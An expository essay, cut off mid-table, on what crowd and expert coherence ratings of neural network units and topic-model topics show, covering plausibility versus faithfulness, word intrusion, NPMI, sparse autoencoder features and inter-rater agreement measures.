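# What Lay Ratings of Coherence Show About Neural Network Interpretations

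## What raters are shown and what their judgments are taken to prove

A coherence rating is a person's judgment of how strongly a set of items, such as photographs or words, shares one recognizable theme. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks collect these ratings to test whether a part of a network has a meaning that people can put into words.

In a typical task, a researcher runs tens of thousands of photographs through an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The network's layers are made up of channels, each a single filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. The researcher takes the nine photographs that activate one channel most strongly and shows them in a grid to a lay rater, someone without training in machine learning, usually a worker on a crowdsourcing platform. The rater judges whether the photographs share a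 theme. If all nine show dogs from the front, the rater answers yes, writes "dog heads" and gives the set a high score. This rating establishes something about the nine photographs, but it is harder to say whether it establishes anything about the network, because the rater has not seen the network's weights, its output, or the other tens of thousands of photographs.

Published tasks vary this design. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) showed crowdworkers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated one channel. The workers named the theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple lines and colours to whole scenes. Each set included three planted misfits to catch careless workers. A channel's "precision" was the share of images that fit the theme, and around 60% of the channels in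 each layer scored above 75%. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) used panels of 100 synthetic images and asked a stricter question, whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. Practice examples taught participants to answer no if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. A channel that responds to vertical stripes would pass the 2014 task and fail the 2020 one, so whether a channel counts as coherent depends on the wording of the question.

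### Units and the pictures that stand for them

A unit is the thing being interpreted, which may be a single neuron, a channel, or a direction in a layer's activations. An activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input, so a layer of *n* neurons turns each input into a list of *n* numbers. A direction is a weighted sum of those numbers, and a single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Many papers call all of these "features". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces this ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. When two papers both report "interpretable features", their raters may well be judging different kinds of object.

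Raters usually see one of two things rather than a unit's numerical activations. They see its maximally activating examples, which are the dataset inputs on which it responds most strongly, or a feature visualization, which is a synthetic image optimized to make the unit respond. The procedure described in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats (gradient ascent on the pixels). The appeal of the synthetic image is that everything in it is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph of a dog's head may also include a collar and grass that did not.

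Without further constraints, however, the procedure produces something close to television static, even though the unit responds to it strongly. Researchers therefore add regularizers, which are extra terms or steps that make the image look more natural. Some penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Others jitter, rotate or rescale the image between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can develop. The strongest restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce, and Gale and colleagues used a generator of this kind to make their panels. Strong regularizers produce the most realistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. This matters for ratings because the realism that makes a picture easy to name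 comes partly from outside the unit.

Some units have no single theme. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It calls such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things. It attributes this to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In InceptionV1, one layer has a fairly clean car detector, and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear in the same place. A low rating for a neuron like this would be a correct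 judgment of the pictures, but it would be misleading to take it as a sign that the neuron does nothing orderly.

A sparse autoencoder, one response to superposition, is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's *N* activations as a longer list of *M* numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers hope that each feature carries a single theme. But the autoencoder's directions depend on the data it was trained on. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a feature for refusing requests that other researchers had found with chat-formatted text, and that failed to generalize when the same language model processed ordinary web text.

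A researcher forms a neuron cluster by grouping neurons that have strong weights between them or activations that rise and fall together, and treats the group as one part of the network. Raters then judge whether the pictures or words for the different neurons belong together.

### Convincing and accurate

A description such as "dog heads" can succeed in two ways, by being plausible or by being faithful. Most later work draws this distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For a unit, that process is the computation that produces the model's behaviour. The paper concerns language systems that explain single predictions. Its worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend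 and accepts a persuasive explanation as the model's actual reasoning, although the explanation does not reflect that reasoning. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility so that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgment of an interpretation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the interpretation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation. They added that usefulness cannot substitute for faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system's heat map highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users do better with this system because a sensible-looking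 heat map signals a correct answer, yet every heat map misrepresents what the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as a third quality beside the other two.

A high rating for a unit carries some information about what activates it, even though the rater knows nothing about the network, because the unit's activations determined which photographs the rater saw. If a unit responded to nothing in particular, its nine strongest images would rarely all show dog heads, although this would happen more often with ImageNet, the usual photograph collection, where about a hundred of the thousand categories are kinds of dog. The rating carries no information about what the rest of the network does with the unit's activation, which is most of what matters for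 faithfulness.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and what task they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their actual work, such as doctors using explanations to make diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, so lay participants can take part and studies can be larger and cost less. Functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants and uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as a model's sparsity.

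Crowd ratings of coherence belong to the category Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded evaluation. They are close to the simplest example on the list, in which people pick the better of two explanations, a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". A more demanding task in the same category asks people to predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. Tasks in this category should keep the essence of the real task they simplify, and coherence ratings may not meet this condition. Raters judge whether nine photographs match, but a person who wants to know why a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves needs a description that is true of the network as well as easy to agree on. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the link between simplified and real tasks as an open problem.

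Their division also has no separate category for faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model, and later authors have changed the meaning of one of its terms to cover it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language systems, uses "functionally-grounded" to mean faithfulness. Two papers can therefore both report a functionally grounded evaluation when one has counted the branches of a decision tree and the other has tested whether an explanation reflects the model.

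### Five claims

Researchers who report a high score like the one for the nine dog heads may mean any of the following, listed from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. People see a common theme in the examples.
2. The theme predicts which new inputs activate the unit strongly. A fresh photograph of a dog's head should do so, and a photograph of a bridge should not.
3. The theme describes the unit over all inputs, including the great majority that activate it weakly or not at all.
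4. The unit affects the output. If a researcher switches it off, which is called ablation, the classifier's answers change.
5. The unit affects the output in the way the description says. Without the dog-head channel, scores for dog breeds should fall on pictures of dogs, and scores for bridges should stay where they were.

The rating measures whether claim 1 holds. Each claim below it needs further evidence, and for each there are known cases in which it fails even though the claim before it holds.

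Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a neuron that responds to static, an example they borrow from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. An optimizer that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that actually activate it. A panel of grey squares is coherent, so claim 1 holds, but anyone who used "grey squares" to pick new inputs for the neuron would pick the wrong ones. Some experimenters test claim 2 directly by asking people which of two new images also activates a unit, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) did in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

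A description can predict strong activations and still fit the unit badly overall. One neuron discussed in *Feature Visualization* seems at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied synthetic images suggest that it responds to fur texture instead, and the dataset images that activate it include a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture. Gale and colleagues measured a starker case in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using ImageNet's category labels instead of raters' answers. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one neuron, 59 were monarch butterflies, a precision of .98. By the 2014 study's standard, the neuron is a butterfly detector. But the test images included 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 contained about 5% of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the neuron at all. At the lower threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, more than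 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only 1,241 of about 720,000 images were monarchs. A threshold that let through one in fifty of the other images would admit more than eleven times as many non-monarchs as there are monarchs. Gale and colleagues accept that the neuron responds to something monarchs have more often than other things do. But "monarch detector" is still the wrong name for it over the full range of inputs, and nobody could have learned that from the top 60 images.

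Claim 4 is a different kind of claim, because a unit may follow a theme closely while the network makes little use of it. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known neuron in a text-prediction network that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated the neuron, the network's ability to label sentiment barely changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues more generally that selectivity and causal contribution are separate questions, and that neither alone is enough to determine how the whole computation is organized.

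The gap between claims 4 and 5 is the easiest to overlook, because an ablation that changes the output feels like confirmation. Lee and colleagues describe an imaginary translation system in which one neuron controls whether the Spanish output takes the masculine article. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. "Doctor" and "male" then describe the neuron's activations equally well, and switching the neuron off has the same effect whichever one it responds to. But if it responds to doctors, the system assigns gender by profession, whereas responding to men implies no such bias. Telling the two descriptions apart requires inputs that fit only one of them, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

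A higher claim on the list does not always include the ones below it. Claim 5 includes claim 4, and claim 3 more or less includes claim 2, but a unit can matter a great deal to the output even if no person can see a theme in it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a comparable scale of six levels and likewise warns against reading it as a chain of logical implications. The top level of that scale is stricter than claim 5 because it requires an account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, claim 1 concerns plausibility. Claims 2 and 3 concern whether a description of one part's responses is accurate, and a faithful interpretation of the unit also requires claim 5.

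### Is human recognition the goal or the starting point?

How much a good rating proves depends partly on how one defines interpretability. Colin and colleagues call it "ultimately a human-centered concept". They define a set of units as more interpretable the better people can recognize the common visual pattern in the images that activate the units most strongly, and extend it to new images. Under that definition, human responses constitute interpretability rather than serve as evidence of some hidden quantity. The definition is coherent, but a unit can meet it whatever its role in the network. Colin and colleagues seem aware of this, because they separately require that the units take part in the model's decisions, and check this by measuring how sensitive the output is to each one.

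Olah and colleagues are more confident in what pictures can show. They consider a feature visualization together with dataset examples "already quite a strong argument" about what a neuron detects, because the visualization establishes a causal link and the dataset examples would reveal a second kind of stimulus if there were one. The visualization does establish a causal link, but only from the input to the neuron, so it bears on claims 2 and 3 and not on claims 4 and 5. Their own case for curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, adds much more evidence to the two kinds of picture. It includes synthetic curves, rotated photographs, a reading of the weights that build the neurons, an account of which later neurons use them, and a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand.

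Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as an indispensable first step, but they hold that it has to give way to tests that could prove it wrong. They argue that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network, and that inspecting pictures by eye makes it easy for researchers to select the ones that suit them. They also complain that too few studies include controlled experiments with human subjects. In their programme, raters help check whether a method informs people, while the claim about the network needs its own test.

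They show what such a test requires by improving one hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function" is too vague for any result to refute. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is refutable but weak, since such neurons might exist and do nothing. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival prediction that if the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons. A grid of nine matching photographs is evidence for the weak version, that a selective neuron exists.

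Lee and colleagues again asked in 2026 that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They found that many current claims do not meet these standards, even when researchers intervene on the network. Changing one feature often shifts several behaviours, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features can appear to drive the same behaviour with no principled way to choose among them.

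## Ratings of how coherent a unit or topic looks

Crowd tests of coherence began with topic models, which are programs that find themes in large collections of documents. The program takes the documents and the number of topics to find, and returns each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It also describes each document as a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% cooking and 30% travel. (People add names like "cooking", since the program outputs only numbers.) There is no list of correct topics to check the output against, so researchers asked people to judge the topics.

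### Rating a topic and finding the intruder

Suppose a model trained on newspaper articles produces a topic whose ten most probable words are *flour, oven, butter, dough, recipe, sugar, bake, pan, cream* and *egg*. In topic rating, a person reads these words and scores how well they go together, usually on a three-point scale. This list should get a 3, and a list that begins *flour, treaty, knee, violin* should get a 1. The task is quick, but the scores are subjective, and a generous rater can find some theme in most lists.

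Word intrusion gives the rater a puzzle with a right answer instead. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, built the puzzles in four steps:

1. Take the topic's five most probable words: *flour, oven, butter, dough, recipe*.
2. Add an intruder that has a low probability in this topic and a high probability in another one, such as *senator*. The low probability makes it unlikely that the intruder fits the theme, as *sugar* would. The high probability elsewhere stops people from rejecting a word just because it is rare.
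3. Shuffle the six words and ask several people which one does not belong.
4. Score the topic by the share of people who pick the intruder.

If seven of eight people pick *senator*, the topic scores 0.875. People who see no theme have to guess, and a guess is right one time in six. A topic can score lower than that if one of its own words stands out more than the intruder. One low-scoring topic from the *New York Times* had *taxis* among a group of political words.

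Before this study, researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, which is how probable a model makes the words in documents it wasn't trained on. Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and had eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, do each set of puzzles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together, usually predicted the held-out text best, but its topics did worst on word intrusion. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older and simpler model, did best in most of the comparisons even though it usually predicted the text less well.

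A better statistical fit to the text therefore did not produce more recognizable topics. However, Chang and colleagues pointed out that the correlated model's topics overlap, so the intruder for one topic may come from a closely related topic, which would make it harder to spot. Some of the gap could then come from how the test picks its intruders.

### Replacing the readers with a formula

Crowd studies are slow and expensive, and researchers soon looked for a formula that would give the same answers. The usual choice became normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

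NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ] ÷ −log P(*a*, *b*)

P(*a*) is the share of short stretches of text, typically ten words long, that contain word *a*, and P(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both words. If *flour* and *oven* each occur in 1% of the stretches and together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the pair scores one third. Unrelated words score about 0, and words that only occur together score 1. A topic's score combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

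Early studies found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with human judgments, and researchers then largely stopped asking people. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. The evidence that NPMI agreed with human judgment came from older models whose topics looked quite different from those of neural models.

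Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing comparison with LDA and two neural models, each producing fifty topics from Wikipedia and fifty from the *New York Times*. At least fifteen crowdworkers judged each topic in each task, because a power calculation had shown that Chang's eight were too few. Dirichlet-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the highest NPMI, and LDA came second. The human results were much closer together, with average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3 and intrusion scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Dirichlet-VAE did better on word intrusion, but LDA did better on ratings. In a resampling test, about a fifth of the significant differences in even the best automated scores did not appear in the human scores.

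Unfamiliar vocabulary partly explains why people gave low ratings to some topics with high NPMI. Dirichlet-VAE produced a topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports (*inc, 6mo, earns, otc*) that had a very high NPMI but an average human rating of only 1.60. Workers said they knew the words about 70% of the time for Dirichlet-VAE, compared with more than 90% for the other two models.

Other topics failed even though their words were familiar. One LDA topic included *bedroom, bath, taxes, listed* and *broker*, and only 23% of workers found its intruder, which is hardly better than guessing. The words come from the newspaper's property listings, so the topic matched a real category of document, but workers did not recognize it from a bare list. A topic drawn from death notices (*condolences, mourns, board of directors*) had a high average rating of 2.60, yet its intrusion score was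 also 23%, perhaps because *board of directors* looked more out of place than the planted word.

Human and automated scores can still disagree when the raters know the subject. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) recruited ten philosophy undergraduates to judge topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. The study compared six kinds of topic model. Five of the students solved 330 intrusion puzzles, each with four topic words and one intruder. Top2Vec had the highest automated coherence of the six models but the lowest intrusion score, 0.693. BERTopic had the second-lowest automated coherence and the highest intrusion score, 0.900.

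The other five students did a new task, topic word mixing, in which they decided whether eight words came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec came first on this task. Its topics were evidently hard to read as single themes but easy to tell apart, so a claim that one model is "more interpretable" than another means little unless the researcher says which task people did. Prouteau and colleagues also confirmed that puzzles are harder when the intruder resembles the topic words, and that some models had received easier puzzles than others. Correcting for this difference did not change the order of the models, although the margins of error were wide.

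### From word lists to pictures of units

A topic is a set of word probabilities, so its five most probable words are a small part of the topic itself. A unit in a neural network has no such list, so researchers pick inputs to represent it. Ratings of units therefore depend on one more selection step than ratings of topics.

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) ran the largest early study of this kind, *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They collected 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualizations from 312 Mechanical Turk workers. Each visualization represented one neuron near the output of an image classifier and showed the six images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images that an optimizer had altered to raise the activation further. Nearly every visualization went to five workers, who described the common feature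 and then rated how easy it was to describe and how confident they felt. For more than 800 of the visualizations, the average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3.

This result is difficult to interpret because workers never saw sets of six unrelated images for comparison, so it is unknown how many random sets would also have passed. Ratings of ease and confidence also describe the rater's own experience. Workers found one neuron easy to describe, but their five descriptions did not match: "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

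The study also shows that a rating can reveal little about the network under investigation. Singla and colleagues wanted to explain the mistakes of an ordinary classifier, but they took the neurons from a second classifier, trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because pictures of its neurons are easier to read. They acknowledged that the features are therefore attributes of the data and may not be represented in the first classifier. Even if a person named every feature correctly, that would not show which features the first classifier contains.

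*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) did compare its neuron labels with random words. The method uses CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to find which of 20,000 common English words best fits the images that activate a neuron. Oikarinen and Weng sampled up to 200 random neurons from each of five layers in two image classifiers. Three Mechanical Turk workers looked at each neuron's ten most activating images and rated their agreement with the label from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. The average rating was 3.57. For ten neurons per layer, the workers saw a random word instead of the label, and the average rating was 2.61.

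A random word should have scored close to 1, but it scored about 2.6, which Oikarinen and Weng attribute to noise in crowdsourced answers. The method's score of 3.57 is therefore best read as a gain of about one point over a random word. Without the random labels, readers would have assumed a floor near 1 and taken the score as moderate approval.

A label that scores higher than a random word may still name the wrong property. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron in an early layer "underwater", and human annotators had described it the same way, but Oikarinen and Weng think it more likely responds to the colour blue. If the ten images all show blue water, "underwater" and "blue" fit them equally well. Oikarinen and Weng also found that labels matched the images that activated a neuron most strongly better than images ranked slightly lower.

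In a separate test without raters, Oikarinen and Weng examined how the labels relate to the network's answers, which the workers' ratings could not show. For each image, they found the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's answer and used its label to guess the image's class. The guess was right for 10.28% of the images, which is far better than chance with a thousand classes and about three times the rate for labels from an older method. Oikarinen and Weng had expected most guesses to be wrong, because the top-contributing neuron often has a role quite different from the class it supports.

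### Scoring more than resemblance

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic designed a more demanding rating to test whether the features of a sparse autoencoder, trained on a single-layer language model, were easier to interpret than the model's neurons. One team member, working blind, scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons. Each sample came from one of eleven bands between zero and the unit's maximum activation, so the scores covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

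The rater formed an interpretation and scored it out of 14, giving points for confidence in it, for how specific it was, and for how well it fitted the text that activated the unit. Up to three points depended on whether it also fitted the words that the unit made more likely to come next. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median sample from a feature scored 12.

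This is better evidence than a rating of top examples. Sampling the whole range of activations tests claim 3 from the previous section, that the description holds for weak activations as well as strong ones, and scores were worse in the lower bands. The points for next words bear on claim 4, that the unit affects the model's output. But the only rater was an expert who had helped write the scoring rules. The result shows that a specialist can interpret these features, but not that a second specialist would interpret them the same way.

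### Human raters as a check on automated ones

Most new rating studies since 2025 instead use a language model or a formula to score the units, and a small group of people rates a sample to confirm that the automated scores are reasonable.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), one of the larger examples, introduced an automated score for how similar a unit's most activating images are. It checked the score with 1,000 Mechanical Turk questions in which workers compared the image sets of two units. When the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, the workers' choices agreed with the scores 55.7% of the time, which is close to chance. When the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, agreement rose to 93.5%. The score evidently distinguishes very uniform sets from very mixed ones. It is much less clear that it can rank two good methods whose scores are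 close, which is the comparison researchers most often want to make.

Later human checks were smaller. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators recruited at a university did the same task as an automated judge, predicting the activations of 30 sparse autoencoder features from written explanations. This is closer to a test of claim 2, that the theme predicts new activating inputs, than to a coherence rating. Their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, 97.3% of the time. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated the plausibility of interpretations for 40 features. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched the automated score on 38 and 37 of the 40. Neither study used the human answers to learn about the features. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) still relies mainly on crowdworkers, but it uses their answers to estimate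 how closely a description follows a neuron's activations, not whether the neuron's top images look alike.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two language models, rather than people, rate the coherence of 25 features from each of three autoencoders on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which autoencoder a feature came from. The study matched the three samples for how often the features activate, a control that many human studies lack. Without it, one autoencoder might have scored higher only because its sample contained more of the rare or the common features. The most compressed autoencoder scored about 0.8 points lower than the standard one. The two models' scores correlated at 0.74, but this does not show that people would agree with either model.

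In topic modelling, NPMI also agreed with human judgment in early checks, and researchers then applied it for years to new kinds of model on which nobody had checked it. A language model can interpret text far better than a formula that counts word pairs, so its ratings may well match human judgment more reliably on new kinds of model. Still, a check on 30 or 40 features from one kind of autoencoder is weak evidence about the next kind.

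### What a difference between two methods can show

The items in all of these ratings were selected because they activate the same unit or have a high probability in the same topic. When the items are the strongest examples, a high average score supports claim 1, that people see a common theme, but little else. A difference between two methods is more informative, since the same people answering the same question bring the same rating habits to both.

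In a 2024 study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, researchers asked people to rate the interpretability of neurons and sparse autoencoder features from 0 to 100. They described the raters as crowdworkers, but had recruited them from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so these were not lay raters. Each rater saw the words and passages that activated a unit most strongly, together with the words whose probability changed most when the researchers switched the unit off. Some units were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a particular task, either choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject or telling professors from nurses by their biographies.

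| Units rated | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on telling professors from nurses | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The 20-point gap in the first row probably means that the inputs that activate a random feature look more alike than those that activate a random neuron, since strict raters or an odd question would have lowered both averages. This is useful to anyone who has to read through hundreds of units, but it does not show that Pythia-70M computes with these features. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to respond to few inputs, and such units tend to have similar top examples whether or not the rest of the network uses them.

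In the other two rows, the features with the largest effects on the network's output also got the highest ratings. The evidence that these features matter comes from the researchers' estimates of how the output would change if the features changed. The ratings came afterwards and added nothing to that evidence. By contrast, the neurons with the largest effects scored 30.2 and 36.0, about the same as random ones, so a researcher who used ratings to find the important neurons would have missed them.

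The choice of task may also have contributed to the score of 81.5. In that classifier's training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, and many of the influential features respond to gendered pronouns and names, which almost anyone can recognize. A task that depended on something less familiar might have produced features that were just as influential but much harder to name.

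The researchers also noticed that raters often described a feature by its subject matter, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Verb agreement depends on the grammar. A rater could give such a feature a high score because the passages share a topic, even though the network uses the feature to track whether a noun is plural.

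## How far raters agree and what agreement shows

An average rating of 3 out of 5 can mean that every rater gave a 3, or that half gave a 1 and half gave a 5, so researchers often report how far their raters agreed. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer, but this share can be high even when the raters barely looked at the items.

### Agreement beyond chance

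Suppose two raters each look at 100 units and say whether the pictures for each unit are coherent. Each rater says yes to 90 units, and their answers combine like this:

| | Rater B says yes | Rater B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A says yes | 82 | 8 |
| Rater A says no | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 units, which sounds like a lot. But two people who said yes at random 90% of the time would both say yes to 81% of the units (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree on 82% without looking at a single picture. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

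kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is low because the raters each rejected ten units but only two of the same ones.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer, averaged over the items. If two of three raters say yes to a unit, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that unit counts as one third. Chance agreement is calculated from all the answers pooled. If 70% of them are yes and 30% are no, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Different people can rate different items, which suits crowdsourcing.

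Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. When nearly every unit looks coherent, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements pull kappa close to zero. Kappa is therefore best read alongside the raw agreement.

### Clusters of words in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) report both figures for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They recorded BERT's final-layer activations for about 210,000 word occurrences in news articles. An algorithm then sorted the occurrences into 1,000 clusters by repeatedly merging groups with similar activations.

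Three annotators judged 279 of these clusters, chosen at random. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences its words came from, and answered up to two questions: whether the cluster was meaningful, and whether it would still be meaningful if combined with its closest neighbour. After a step to resolve disagreements, 243 clusters (87.1%) counted as meaningful, as did 142 of the 187 combined pairs (75.9%). Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. Dalvi and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, a label that starts at 0.61 on a common scale.

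These clusters group word representations, not neurons. Each item in a cluster is one occurrence of a word, described by the activations of every neuron in the layer. One cluster contains places in Germany, for example, and another contains decimal numbers used as percentages. The paper's methods section confusingly refers to clustering "hidden nodes", but the algorithm it gives assigns words to clusters. The 87.1% therefore shows that BERT gives similar activations to words that people also see as related, but it doesn't measure how many of BERT's neurons, or groups of neurons, have a recognizable theme.

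The kappa values may overstate how far the annotators agreed with one another, because they compare each annotator with a final answer derived from the annotators' own answers. On the first question, each annotator differed from the final answer on about 8% of clusters, so two annotators could have differed from each other on as many as 17%. Kappa between them would then have been only 0.2 to 0.3.

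Raw agreement was 91.7% on the first question and 82.1% on the second, even though kappa was slightly higher on the second. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 79% on the first and 50% on the second. The annotators said yes to the first question so often that even 91.7% agreement was only moderately better than chance.

### Agreeing that there is a theme and agreeing what it is

Both questions in the BERT study had yes-or-no answers (with an option for "don't know"), so two annotators could agree that a cluster was meaningful while having different meanings in mind. The annotators also named the clusters and ended up with 174 labels. But they picked from a shared list that grew as they worked, so matching names would not have been independent evidence that they had the same meaning in mind.

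In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) measured the two kinds of agreement separately. They added a small network to a bird species classifier that reproduced the classifier's scores for each species from just five features. Five annotators saw heatmaps of the image regions that activated these features, sorted the heatmaps into groups and named the groups. They could leave out any heatmap that made no sense to them.

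The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps had a theme. The most common outcome was that all five named a heatmap, and the next most common was that none did. They agreed less on the names. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched one annotator's groups of heatmaps with another's, the names meant the same thing for only 57% of the heatmaps in the matched groups, on average. The average rose to 98% when they also counted pairs in which one name included the other, as "wing and eye" includes "wing". For two of the twelve species, exact agreement was 0% for one pair of annotators and 100% for another.

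Descriptions vary more when people write them in their own words. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three crowdworkers each wrote a sentence about the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit. For one unit, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These answers overlap, since a snake is long and thin, but they lead to different predictions about whether the unit would respond to a photograph of a garden hose. Across seven networks, the average similarity between descriptions of the same unit ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

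Other researchers later tried to use these descriptions as correct answers for testing automatic labelling methods. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that, on 103 neurons for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar, labelling every neuron "depictions" scored better overall than any of the real methods. When people's descriptions differ, the word closest to all of them is one that fits any picture. A researcher can get high agreement by accepting vaguer descriptions.

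The same gap appears among specialists. The two researchers who rated 40 features for *From Input to Output* agreed on 92.5% of them when judging whether an interpretation was plausible, with a kappa of 0.83. They also judged whether the inputs that activate a feature and the words it promotes share a meaning, differ in an understandable way (a feature that responds to cats and promotes "cute"), or have no clear connection. Here they agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.58.

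### A blinded test of written descriptions

A pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected scores and descriptions together. It compared three ways of making pictures for 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on the image network DINOv3. MACO adjusts pixels directly. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that leads an image generator to produce pictures that activate the feature. EnergyDPS, the study's own method, steers an image generator towards such pictures without a prompt.

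Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four pictures at a time without knowing which method had made them. They wrote a short description of what the pictures had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. The average scores were:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
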